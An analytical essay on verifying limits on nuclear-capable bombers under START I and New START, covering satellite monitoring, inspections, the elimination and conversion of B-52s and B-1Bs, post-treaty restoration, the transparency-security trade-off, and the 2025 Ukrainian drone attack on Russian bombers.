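Satellites would reveal little about a bomber's load, so Morić and Korda keep New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead. They offer more on weapons in storage, where radar can reveal movement even if no satellite observed it. A radar satellite records the phase of each echo, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. The phases from two passes match unless something, such as a truck, has disturbed the surface in between. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, this method showed the tracks of military vehicles in fields near a base at Yelnya.

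To make such tracks clearer, the owner of a weapons store could cover its access roads with compacted sand or lay metal chains across them, which passing trucks would shift. Concrete blocks in front of the bunker doors would slow any removal because the owner would need heavy equipment to lift them. These measures are cheap and reveal little about the weapons. But they work only at declared sites, and Morić and Korda accept that a few weapons could still move unnoticed.

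Finding undeclared stores would depend on spotting the fences, bunkers and loading areas that usually surround nuclear weapons. Commercial satellite images have shown such construction in Belarus and the United States. Morić and Korda argue that a hidden stockpile large enough to matter would need similar protection. They are probably right about hundreds of weapons, but a few dozen cruise missiles might fit into an existing military depot without much new building.

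The United States and Russia would find it hard to build a bomber in secret because they assemble bombers in a few large halls at well-known locations. Analysts could keep a running count of the bombers leaving these halls, as START I's factory monitors could for mobile missiles, and compare it with the number of bombers they see at air bases.

The comparison is useful only if the whole fleet is visible, and radar can't detect bombers under a metal hangar roof because microwaves don't pass through it. Satellite orbits are also predictable, so crews can move bombers between passes. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, according to a study that Morić and Korda cite, so a satellite has a reasonable chance of passing overhead during the work, but a crew can tow a bomber indoors in minutes. More satellites would shorten the gaps between passes, but a crew that knows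 the schedule could still use a short gap to move a bomber.

Morić and Korda suggest that owners could bring mobile missile launchers into view at set times, on demand or continuously, but they are less specific about bombers. START I's displays would be the obvious model, except that the owner would have to open its hangars during the display, as it already did with the shelters for road-mobile missiles, and would get less than 12 hours' notice. The quota could also be larger, because neither side would have to host a foreign team. One display a month at each base would guarantee 72 hours of visibility a year, six times as much as START I did.

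## Inspecting, converting and destroying bombers

Satellites could count every bomber if every hangar were open, but they couldn't establish which ones can carry nuclear weapons. A B-52H's ability to carry them depends largely on a few boxes and cable connectors inside the aircraft. Inspectors have to examine these in person, unless the owner alters the aircraft so drastically that a photograph is enough.

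### Learning what to look for

An inspector who has never seen a nuclear cruise missile may not recognise one. START I therefore required exhibitions, at which each side showed the other its bombers and missiles.

Under Article XI, the owner had to exhibit each type and variant of ALCM bomber and demonstrate the largest number of long-range nuclear ALCMs it was equipped to carry. Inspectors compared the aircraft's dimensions with the database. If these missiles had been flight-tested from a bomber type, the owner also had to exhibit its other versions, such as the conventional and training ones, and show how they differed. At separate exhibitions of the ALCMs, inspectors checked the missiles' dimensions and saw what distinguished any exempt conventional missile.

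The owner had to exhibit only a sample of its nuclear bombers, but every conventional bomber, training bomber and former bomber listed in its initial declaration. Aircraft in the last three groups were exempt from the warhead count, so each one had to meet the treaty's conversion requirements.

Exhibitions could not help inspectors distinguish between weapons that looked the same. The American conventional air-launched cruise missile looked identical to the nuclear version from the outside, so START counted it as nuclear, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000). Past efforts to agree with Russia on a way to tell them apart had failed.

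### Eight hours at Dyess

On 29 May 2009, about six months before START I expired, a Russian-led team of ten inspectors visited Dyess Air Force Base in Texas, home of the 7th Bomb Wing's B-1Bs.

Under START I, the host got at least 16 hours' notice that an inspection team was coming, but the team named the base only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any aircraft subject to inspection from leaving. For a satellite display, the owner had twelve hours to carry it out after learning which base the other side had chosen. A government could still have used the first 16 hours to move illegal bombers away from all its bases, but a burst of flights just before an inspection would have looked suspicious.

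Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the team spent about eight hours inspecting the bombers and weapons storage areas. The team checked that there were no nuclear-capable ALCMs on the base and that the B-1Bs could not carry them. Either check alone would have left a gap, because missiles could be brought in from elsewhere for aircraft able to carry them, and an inspector might miss a fitting on one of many aircraft.

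At the end of an inspection, the team leader and an American escort filled in a report. The official *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis* says, in discussing the destruction of missiles, that officials in the inspecting country's capital made the formal judgment on compliance after studying such a report. So although the treaty compliance officer at Dyess said the team had found the base in compliance, the formal judgment was up to officials in Moscow.

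### New START's two kinds of inspection

START I allowed 28 inspections a year: 15 to check declared data, ten to count the warheads on missiles, and three at sites that no longer held treaty weapons. New START allowed 18 a year, in two categories.

| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Bases for ICBMs, missile submarines and nuclear bombers | Other declared sites, such as storage, repair and elimination facilities, and former weapons sites |
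| What inspectors checked | Declared numbers and types, and the warheads on selected missiles | Weapons not in service, and completed conversions and eliminations |
| Yearly maximum for each side | 10 | 8 |

The reduction was smaller than it looks because each Type One inspection combined a data check with a warhead count. Counting each as two START I inspections brings the total back to 28.

The United States had three ICBM bases, two submarine bases and three nuclear bomber bases. With ten Type One inspections a year, Russia could visit each base once and have two inspections left over.

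Both sides used almost all of their inspection quotas. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that together they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications by the time Russia suspended its participation. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, or 324 between them over nine years, and inspections stopped in early 2020, just after the ninth year ended.

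New START also gave every heavy bomber a unique identifier, which START I had required only for mobile missiles. Inspectors could therefore check individual aircraft as well as totals. Suppose the database lists 20 bombers at a base and inspectors find 20, but one has the identifier of an aircraft that should be in a repair plant. A simple count would miss the discrepancy, but with identifiers the owner would have to explain why a bomber it had declared out of service was back at its base. Inside Defense reported that the American official who led the negotiations called the bomber inspections fairly rigorous.

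Inspectors also had radiation detectors. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes their use on missiles, where a detector could confirm that an object beside the warheads, declared to be ballast or a decoy, was not nuclear. Detectors were of limited use for bombers, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on board. A nuclear-capable B-52H and a conventional one would both show only background radiation, since detectors can help show whether a weapon is present but not whether an aircraft could carry one.

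### Cutting up the B-52s

Destroying a bomber settles that question for good. START I's elimination procedure had three steps:

1. Cut off the tail section, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint.
2. Separate the wings from the fuselage, at any point.
3. Cut the rest of the fuselage in two where the wings had joined it, again away from an assembly joint.

This left five pieces. The rule about joints mattered because mechanics can reassemble an aircraft that was taken apart at its factory joints. The negotiators had already seen the Soviet Union weld sections back onto some of the launch vehicles for SS-23 missiles that it had cut up under the INF Treaty. START I therefore required each side to shorten the chassis of an eliminated missile launcher by at least 0.78 metres and banned reattaching the pieces.

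The procedure did not fit the B-2, a flying wing with no tail to cut off. The two sides agreed that neither would eliminate a tailless bomber until their joint commission had settled on a method. START I also allowed a country to remove a bomber from the count by putting it on permanent display or turning it into a ground trainer.

The US Air Force destroyed 365 B-52s at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, where it stores retired aircraft. Workers removed useful parts and then cut up the bombers, many with a steel blade of about six tonnes dropped from a crane. The pieces lay in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them, and were then scrapped.

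By late 1996 the Air Force had retired all the bombers it planned to dismantle and moved them to a central elimination site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On* (1996). The American bomber total had fallen from 574 in 1990 to 327. Retiring an aircraft did not remove it from the count, so a B-52 stored in the desert without engines still counted until it was cut up. The Air Force destroyed the last of its B-52Gs at Davis-Monthan in December 2013, under New START.

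Elimination is the easiest kind of reduction to verify because the bomber's remains are tens of metres long and stay in view for months, and no inspector has to look inside a working aircraft. But the owner can't use an eliminated bomber for anything else, so both sides also wanted to allow conversion.

### Converting the B-1B and the B-52H

Conversion removes a bomber's nuclear capability but keeps it flying with conventional weapons. The Air Force took the B-1B off nuclear missions in the 1990s but did not finish the physical changes until 2011.

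Technicians altered each B-1B in two ways. They welded a metal sleeve into the attachment points for its external pylons so that cruise missile pylons would no longer fit. They also removed the two cable connectors in each weapons bay that carried the arming signal to a nuclear weapon. An inspector could check both alterations with a flashlight.

Converting the whole B-1B fleet also removed the need to tell nuclear B-1Bs from conventional ones. Under New START, a type of bomber left the treaty's limits once none of its aircraft were equipped for nuclear weapons. An agreed statement added specific verification and transparency measures for the B-1Bs after that point.

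The B-52H was a harder case because the Air Force wanted to keep some of the fleet nuclear. It planned for up to 60 nuclear-capable bombers in all, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Conventional Thinking*. The 20 B-2s were to keep both their nuclear and conventional roles, so the remaining cuts had to come from the B-52s.

Pentagon officials had seen the difficulty in 2000, when they were planning for a START III that never came about. One of them told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the United States would have to remove mountings to prove to Russia that a B-52 could no longer carry the nuclear ALCM. But the conventional version used the same mountings, and no other American aircraft could fire it, so removing them would have deprived the Air Force of a weapon it used often.

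The conversion it eventually chose was mostly electrical. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* quotes a 2018 Russian letter that describes the work. Technicians removed an interconnection box and the code enabling switch, which is part of the equipment for unlocking nuclear weapons. They fitted a plate where the switch had been, removed the relevant cable connectors and capped the loose wires. None of the listed steps affects the mountings.

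The Air Force had begun this work by September 2015 and finished by March 2017. It converted 41 aircraft, of which 30 are in the active fleet and ten are in long-term storage, according to Scappatura and Tanter. The other crashed. According to TWZ, the small fins that only the nuclear-capable B-52Hs still have are antennas.

### Russia's objection

The limits took effect on 5 February 2018. The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, the most the treaty allowed.

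On the same day, Russia formally told Washington that it "cannot confirm that these strategic arms have been rendered incapable" of nuclear use. It was referring to the 41 B-52Hs and 56 launch tubes on missile submarines, which the United States had also converted and stopped counting. With all of them included, the American total was 897.

Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint about the bombers concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bay. Inspectors could see that a plate had replaced a box, but under New START's procedures they could not test whether the remaining equipment could still work with a nuclear weapon. Russian officials accepted that inspectors could check whether the Americans had followed the conversion procedure, but objected that nobody could see whether the result was irreversible.

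Washington replied that its conversions complied with the treaty, which required converted bombers to be unable to use nuclear weapons but did not require the change to be permanent. According to TWZ, it is unclear what further steps, if any, Washington took to satisfy Russia about the B-52Hs.

The American reply seems right about the law. New START required differences that satellites could observe or inspectors could see, and an inspector who opens the right panel can see that a switch is missing. But Russia had a real grievance, because the overall limit of 800 was meant to restrain breakout by covering reserves such as aircraft that mechanics could quickly make nuclear again. The bombers mattered much less to the warhead limit, since including 41 more would have added only 41 warheads to the count.

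Some Americans have since supported Russia's argument that the B-52 conversion can be reversed. Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, called the conversion "a hedge against future uncertainty". He thought that the wiring was probably still in place and that the Air Force could reinstall what it had removed. An official in the B-52 programme office said that the Air Force knew how to do the work and that it was "relatively easy".

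### How hard is a conversion to undo?

A treaty partner should care more about how long it would take to reverse a bomber's conversion, and whether anyone would notice, than about what the converted bomber can do today. The three American methods differ greatly in these respects.

The Air Force estimated that restoring nuclear capability to some B-52Hs would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each for roughly 30 aircraft (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that restoration would cost "a great deal of money". He and the Air Force may have meant different costs, since refitting a switch costs much less than keeping more crews and aircraft ready for nuclear missions.

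| | Destroyed B-52 | Converted B-1B | Converted B-52H |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Tail, wings and fuselage cut apart | Pylon attachments blocked by welded sleeves; arming connectors removed | Enabling switch, interconnection box and connectors removed; wires capped |
| How the other side could check | Satellite images over 90 days | Inspectors looking at the attachments and weapons bays | Inspectors looking at the equipment; fins missing outside |
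| What reversal takes | A new aircraft | Removing the sleeves and refitting the connectors | Refitting the parts, for perhaps $150,000 an aircraft |
| Would satellites notice? | Yes, during production | Possibly, if the aircraft carried external pylons | Only if they could see the fins |

The B-1B's welded sleeves are a better safeguard than the B-52H's missing boxes, but they are not permanent either. The Air Force still has 44 B-1Bs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), the House-passed defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Air Force to study whether it could restore the B-1B's nuclear role.

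START I added a legal barrier by banning the return of non-nuclear bombers to nuclear roles. This helped while the treaty was in force, because inspectors needed to find only one restored aircraft to establish a violation, but it gave no protection after the treaty expired. A physical change such as welding can outlast the agreement that required it, so negotiators who worry about that period have good reason to insist on one.

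The more thoroughly a conversion disables an aircraft's nuclear equipment, the more likely it is to damage conventional equipment that shares its mountings and wiring. The Air Force had no need for external cruise missiles on the B-1B, so it lost little at the time by blocking the pylons. It would have lost much more by doing the same on the B-52H, so Russia got a weaker conversion.

### Restoring the B-52Hs after New START

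In June 2024, with Russia's participation in New START suspended and China's arsenal growing, defence bills in both houses of Congress would have required the Air Force to make about 30 B-52Hs nuclear-capable again (Defense News' *Congress wants to restore nukes on conventional B-52 bombers* (2024)). The law that President Biden signed that December allows but does not require the secretary of the Air Force to restore the bombers' nuclear capability once the treaty is no longer in force.

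If the secretary uses this power, the law requires the process to begin by 7 March 2026, 30 days after the treaty expired, and to finish by the end of 2029. Scappatura and Tanter note that it is unclear from the wording whether the law covers the ten converted aircraft in storage as well as the 30 in service.

The Air Force has said repeatedly that it is ready to deploy more nuclear weapons once the treaty no longer applies. General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, which runs the bomber force, said so in June 2025 (*Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025). After the treaty expired, a spokesperson for the command told TWZ that it could convert the entire B-52 fleet "if directed by the President".

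No such order seems to have become public. Bussiere's successor did not mention restoration in the bomber section of his testimony to the Senate in April 2026 (Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*). At the end of July, the Congressional Research Service wrote only that Congress had permitted restoration. Also in July, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said only that the United States had confirmed it was ready to re-equip some of its aircraft for nuclear weapons, as Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. The Air Force could have started without announcing it, and Russia no longer has inspectors who could find out.

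Restoring all 30 would raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52Hs from 46 to 76, though both figures are slightly uncertain. The 46 comes from a 2022 State Department fact sheet, while the Federation of American Scientists estimates that about 42 have nuclear certification, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. to Analyze Options for New Bomber*. A B-52 crashed in June 2026, so the maximum may now be 75, but the Congressional Research Service still gives 76.

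The fleet's maximum load would in theory rise from 920 ALCMs to 1,520, but the B-52s have only about 500 assigned to them and may not currently carry any other nuclear weapon. Davis told the Senate that only 53% of the B-52 fleet is available at any one time, a ten-year high. Mechanics often have to take parts from one aircraft to get another flying.

At that rate, about 24 of the 46 nuclear-capable aircraft would be ready on a typical day. With 20 missiles each, they could carry about 490, nearly the whole stock. Restoring 30 more bombers would therefore add almost no striking power at first, but it would let the Air Force spread the same missiles over more aircraft and give it more choice of which bombers to prepare in a crisis.

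That could change in the 2030s. The Air Force plans to buy 1,087 Long Range Standoff weapons, a new nuclear cruise missile, and to put the first into service in 2030, just after the deadline for restoring the bombers. That would be too few to fill 76 B-52s, and the new B-21 bomber will carry the same missile. But Russian planners who cannot inspect the aircraft may count all 76 as nuclear.

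## What visibility costs: espionage, attack and the pull toward dispersal

Inspectors who come to an air base to count bombers also learn where the fuel is, how the guards work and how many of the aircraft can fly. This information would help someone planning an attack. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, and they think it is the main reason states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

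### A bargain with two conditions

In their model, state B can try to arm itself in secret, and state A can respond by attacking or by arming too. Conflict and arms races are expensive, so both states could be better off with a deal in which B agrees not to arm and A gives B a better settlement of their dispute.

Time is divided into short periods, and in each one B can pay to try to arm. If the attempt works, A finds out at once, because B has every reason to show off its new strength. If it fails, A may still detect it, and if A does, the deal ends.

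A deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the monitoring side detects cheating often enough to make it unprofitable for the other side. The security requirement is that the monitoring side doesn't learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it knows.

The simplest case is a deal without inspectors, in which A relies on its own satellites and spies. With one abbreviation, G, the condition for such a deal is:

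δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

- **δ** is the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period.
- **λ** is the chance that one period's attempt to arm succeeds.
- **k** is what the attempt costs B.
- **G** is how much better off B would be after arming than after being caught.
- **τ** is the chance that A detects an attempt that has failed.
- **S** is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by having a deal. It is the most that A can offer B for complying.

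The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which equals the expected gain from arming minus the cost. The left side is the reward B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if the attempt to arm succeeds (probability λ), because success reveals the attempt, or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)).

As an illustration, suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and G = 6. In the model, everything in dispute is worth 1 per period, or 20 over all future periods at this discount factor, so B's gain from arming, G, is almost a third of the total.

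- Temptation: 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 − 0.05 = 0.52
- Expected loss: 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 1 = 0.095 + 0.855τ

The deal works if τ is at least 0.425 / 0.855, or about 0.497, so A needs to detect about half of B's failed attempts in each period. Half is enough because B would usually need several periods to succeed. In each period, B has a 10% chance of success and about a 45% chance of detection, so if it kept trying, it would have only about an 18% chance of arming before A caught it.

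The required detection rate depends heavily on what B stands to gain. If G were 3, A would need to detect only about 16% of failed attempts. If G were 12, even certain detection would not be enough.

### How opening up can defeat a deal

Suppose A's satellites detect only 30% of failed attempts, and inspectors would raise this to 60%. If the inspectors learned nothing else useful, B could let them in and the deal would work. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting cheating was. Their result assumes that periods are short enough for A to respond before B can achieve much, so it fails in the example where G is 12.

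But inspectors do learn other things. The deal now has to give A at least as much as it could get by attacking with the inspectors' knowledge. It also has to give B at least as much as it could get by expelling them and starting to arm. Together these demands can't exceed the total value in dispute:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)V_B] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

W_A is what A expects from a conflict while B is open to inspection, W_B is what B expects from a conflict once it has armed, and V_B is what B expects if there is no deal. The 1 at the start is the value of the current period.

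In the example, the two states would get 19 between them without a deal, which is the total of 20 minus the surplus. W_B is V_B + 6. If the inspectors' knowledge improves A's prospects in a conflict by g, the condition becomes:

1.52 + 0.95(19 + g) ≤ 20

So g can be at most about 0.45, or just over 2% of the total value. Inspections that improved A's prospects by 0.2 would leave room for a deal. If B lost what A gained, the detection rate A needs would rise slightly, to about 0.52. Inspections that improved A's prospects by 1 would rule out a deal even if they caught every attempt to cheat. B would turn the inspectors away whether or not it meant to cheat, so A couldn't infer B's intentions from the refusal.

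How much inspectors learn by accident depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have helped the United States choose targets.

### Iraq and the Cold War

Iraq is a striking case. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched it for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it had something to hide.

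Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with his personal security, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes but also guarded him. He had good reason to worry, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection would endanger the regime.

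This explains the obstruction well, but it may not be the only reason. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so it also stood to gain from keeping inspectors at a distance.

The Cold War evidence comes largely from government documents in Coe and Vaynman's online appendix. The CIA wrote in a 1951 estimate that freer inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets, which is almost the same tradeoff as in the model. According to a top secret American paper from 1963, Moscow's main worry about inspectors was that they would find targets for a strike on its forces.

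The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It still needed to know whether a Soviet plant that made the legal SS-25 missile was also making the banned SS-20, which looked much like it. Its solution was a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the plant without revealing the technical details of the legal ones.

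The evidence has weaknesses. Few internal Soviet records are available, so the account of Soviet thinking relies partly on public statements. A government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always complain about espionage. Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting Moscow to refuse. On the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly concealed waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman treat this as a reassessment of the risk, but leaders who already wanted the treaty had a motive to reach that conclusion.

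The appendix also dates SALT I to 1979 instead of 1972, so the gap between it and the failed missile freeze of 1964 appears to be fifteen years rather than eight. The comparison still holds, because satellites did improve in those eight years.

The paper's best-known figure is that its cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. This measures the size of the arms races studied, and is weak evidence of how often the trade-off prevented a deal.

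### The drone attack of 1 June 2025

In the model, the state that monitors is also the one that might attack, but the most damaging attack on strategic bombers in recent years came from a country outside the treaty.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. Operators steered the drones by onboard camera. The service said it used 117 drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly redeploys bombers to Far East bases after Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*. President Zelensky said preparations had begun eighteen months earlier.

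Ukraine named four bases as targets: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo nearer Moscow. Liang (2025) reports in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* that all confirmed losses were at Belaya and Olenya. Another truck reportedly caught fire on its way to a fifth base, Ukrainka, in the far east.

Counts of the damage vary a great deal:

| Who counted | What they counted | Aircraft |
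|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | Aircraft hit | 41 |
| Janes, a defence analysis company | Heavily damaged or destroyed | At least 22 |
| Liang, from officials' statements and analysts' work on images | Destroyed | 12: seven Tu-95MS, four Tu-22M3 and a cargo plane |
| US officials | Destroyed | Around 10 |

The Janes figure comes from Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* Much of the disagreement is about damaged aircraft. An analyst quoted by The Insider counted eleven bombers destroyed, as Liang did, plus up to eight damaged, some of which may have been unable to fly before the attack. The Insider itself estimates that 12 to 14 bombers, up to 15% of the fleet, went out of service at least temporarily.

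Only the Tu-95MS losses affected forces that New START counted. The seven lost were about 13% of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists estimated were in service, though that estimate is very uncertain. *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* (Starchak, 2025) reports that Russia no longer makes the Tu-95MS and builds about one strategic bomber a year, so replacing the seven would take at least seven years. Slow production helps a treaty partner notice an illegal bomber, but it also makes lost bombers slower to replace.

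Anyone could have found the aircraft. A few days before the attack, UNITED24 Media reported that an open-source analyst had published satellite images on 26 May showing 40 Tu-22M3s and 11 Tu-95MSs at Olenya. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation ‘Spiderweb’* (2025) that "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there.

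Commercial satellites also let analysts check Ukraine's claims. Russia cleaned up the parking areas and moved in other aircraft, according to the research group Tochnyi, but analysts could still work out which of the original aircraft were gone.

### Did New START keep the bombers in the open?

Within days, several commentators blamed the treaty. Michael Flynn, briefly President Trump's national security adviser in 2017, wrote that the bombers "HAVE to be out in full view due to nuclear treaty obligations", according to Asianet Newsable. bne IntelliNews' *START missile treaty exposed Russia’s nuclear bombers to Ukrainian drone attack* (2025) made the same claim. It also wrongly said that Putin and Biden had signed the treaty in January 2021, when they had extended it.

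The claim is wrong because New START's ban on concealment exempted environmental shelters, which, as Podvig pointed out, include hangars. He said an owner had to leave bombers in the open only if it wanted to declare them eliminated.

Russia had also suspended its participation in the treaty more than two years before the attack, and had already stopped sending data and admitting inspectors. It is very unlikely that it would have kept risking its bombers to follow a rule about how to park them.

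A weaker claim, that decades of treaty practice encouraged both countries to leave bombers outside, is more plausible because START I let each side ask the other to display its bombers in the open. But each display lasted only six hours, so an air force with hangars could have rolled its aircraft out and then put them back. New START seems to have dropped the displays.

Starchak gives several other reasons why Russia had no bomber shelters. Planners assumed nobody would attack part of a nuclear force, because doing so might provoke a nuclear response. Commanders thought hangars would slow down take-offs and tie bombers to the few bases that had them. The defence industry was slow to produce anything new, even after political leaders had decided on it. Russian commanders had talked about shelters since Ukrainian drones hit the bomber base at Engels in 2022, but the defence minister did not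 publicly promise any until July 2024. Days before the attack, he saw a model of a partly open fabric shelter that would not have stopped a drone.

These reasons do not include the treaty. Starchak does say that New START allowed shelters only if they did not hinder monitoring, but the exception in the treaty has no such condition. If Russian planners believed it did, that may have put them off building large closed shelters, but there seems to be no evidence that they read the treaty that way.

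The bombers were also crowded together, mostly for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Starchak writes that only about a quarter of Russia's roughly one hundred military airfields have the 3,000-metre runway these bombers need, and that only four were suitable as permanent bases. After repeated attacks on Engels, commanders moved some of its bombers to Belaya and Olenya, where the drones attacked them.

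Russia has since changed its mind about shelters. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 satellite images showed new shelters at the Khalino and Saki airfields, and that some at Saki went up within days. By 20 June 2026 Russia was building shelters at Engels big enough for Tu-95MSs and Tu-160s, according to TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers*.

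The drones are a much more obvious explanation than the end of any restraint New START had placed on Russia. The treaty had expired four months before that image, but the minister's promise came while it was still in force.

### The case for many small missiles

Drones are a new threat to bombers on the ground, but the objection to keeping a nuclear force in a few places is old. An enemy that can destroy much of the force by striking first may be tempted to do so in a crisis, and the owner, knowing this, may be tempted to launch early. A force of a few large weapons is the easiest to count, but it may make war more likely for this reason.

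In 1983 this worry led the Scowcroft Commission, which President Reagan had appointed to study the future of American missiles, to recommend a small ICBM with one warhead. The immediate problem was where to put the MX, a large missile with ten warheads, because the government had spent years looking for a safe base for it. The commission proposed putting 100 MXs in existing silos while work began on the small missile for the 1990s. It insisted that these two steps and arms control belonged together, according to an article from the time on the Belfer Center's website.

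A simple calculation shows why the number of warheads per missile matters. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each silo and always destroys it:

| Force attacked | Warheads the attacker uses | Warheads it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads each | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead each | 2,000 | 1,000 |

An attack on the first force destroys five warheads for each one used, while an attack on the second uses two for each one destroyed, leaving the attacker with a net loss of warheads. A missile that can move is even harder to attack. The small missile would weigh about 15 tons, light enough to be based in several ways that could survive an attack, according to the Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission*.

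The commission saw that counting rules would also have to change. A treaty that limited missiles or launchers would count a small missile the same as the Soviet SS-18, which carried many warheads, and so would reward both sides for building large ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported in 1983 that the commission thought this would be "destabilizing in the extreme". The commission wanted rules that would encourage both sides to move to less vulnerable weapons. *In Focus* questioned why the Soviet Union, which had the advantage in large missiles, would agree.

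A September 1983 letter to Scowcroft (Reagan Library, 1983) proposed requiring each side to destroy three warheads for every new one it put on a multiple-warhead ICBM. A simpler version, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, would have required destroying two warheads for every new one, whatever the missile. The United States never deployed the small missile.

To an attacker, an air base with 20 bombers is much like a missile with many warheads, because one successful strike destroys them all. New START favoured bombers because they are too slow for a surprise attack, but they are still vulnerable to one while on the ground.

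### Can a weapon be easy to count and hard to hit?

The best reply to this objection is that a treaty partner, unlike an attacker, does not need to know where a weapon is now, as with missile submarines. New START relied on this distinction for mobile missiles and, unlike START I, did not restrict where deployed launchers could go. The official *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the treaty let mobile missiles operate unhampered in the field because they are hard to destroy there and therefore stabilizing. Each launcher still had a home base in the database, inspectors could visit that base, and the owner had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. The notice let satellite operators know when to look for the missile without revealing where it would be later.

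Dispersal made Russia's launchers safer but harder to check. The United States might not see a launcher for weeks if it could be anywhere in Russia, and an undeclared launcher in a forest would have looked much like a declared one. The two governments accepted this trade-off at a time when they also had inspectors.

As with drones, a cheat has to hide more small missiles than large ones, which helps verification. To conceal 100 warheads, a government could hide ten large missiles or 100 small ones. If each hidden missile had an independent 1% chance of giving the scheme away, the other side would have about a 10% chance of discovering the large missiles and a 63% chance of discovering the small ones. Each small missile is probably easier to hide, though, which would shrink this advantage.

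Another reply is that vulnerable bombers don't matter much to a country that has other nuclear weapons. Podvig said that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation, which depends on missiles on land and at sea. Bombers make up only 12 to 13% of Russia's nuclear delivery systems, by Starchak's figures. Russia could still retaliate after losing seven of them, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons.

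This argument is persuasive for Russia and the United States today. It would be less persuasive if treaties pushed countries toward bombers, as START I's generous counting rule was meant to do, because an attack on air bases would then destroy a larger share of the force.

Shelters could make bombers safer, and satellites could still count the aircraft inside if owners had to open the doors on request. According to Tochnyi, a drone that hit an earth-covered shelter at Belaya left only superficial burns. Shelters would do little against a nuclear attack. To survive one, bombers would need to be in the air or spread over more bases. Russia moved dozens of bombers to more remote bases after the drone attack, but it has few runways long enough for them.

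Opening the doors also exposes the bombers to attack by a third country, a risk that START's negotiators had less reason to consider. They were thinking about two governments that could see each other's bombers and were not at war with each other. Today anyone can buy satellite images, and a third country may already have drones hidden near the base. A six-hour display would give that country a chance to strike. A government in Russia's position would probably refuse such displays during the war, even if it trusted the United States completely.

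## Applying the tests to autonomous weapons

The small drones that Ukraine hid near Russian air bases had human operators, who steered them by camera. With different software, similar drones could look for bombers on their own. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. Someone who opened a crate of drones could not tell by looking whether they were autonomous.

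START dealt with lookalike bombers by giving the owner a reason to make the versions look different. That is harder with autonomous weapons, because the versions may differ only in their software, and an owner can load new software onto a whole fleet far faster than it can convert bombers.

### What would a treaty limit?

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the simplest to check. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note that most such vehicles have no room for a crew, so inspectors could easily tell them from piloted ones. Inspectors could also look for bomb bays, gun mounts and attachment points under the wings. But in *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) considers it too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already have armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up soon.

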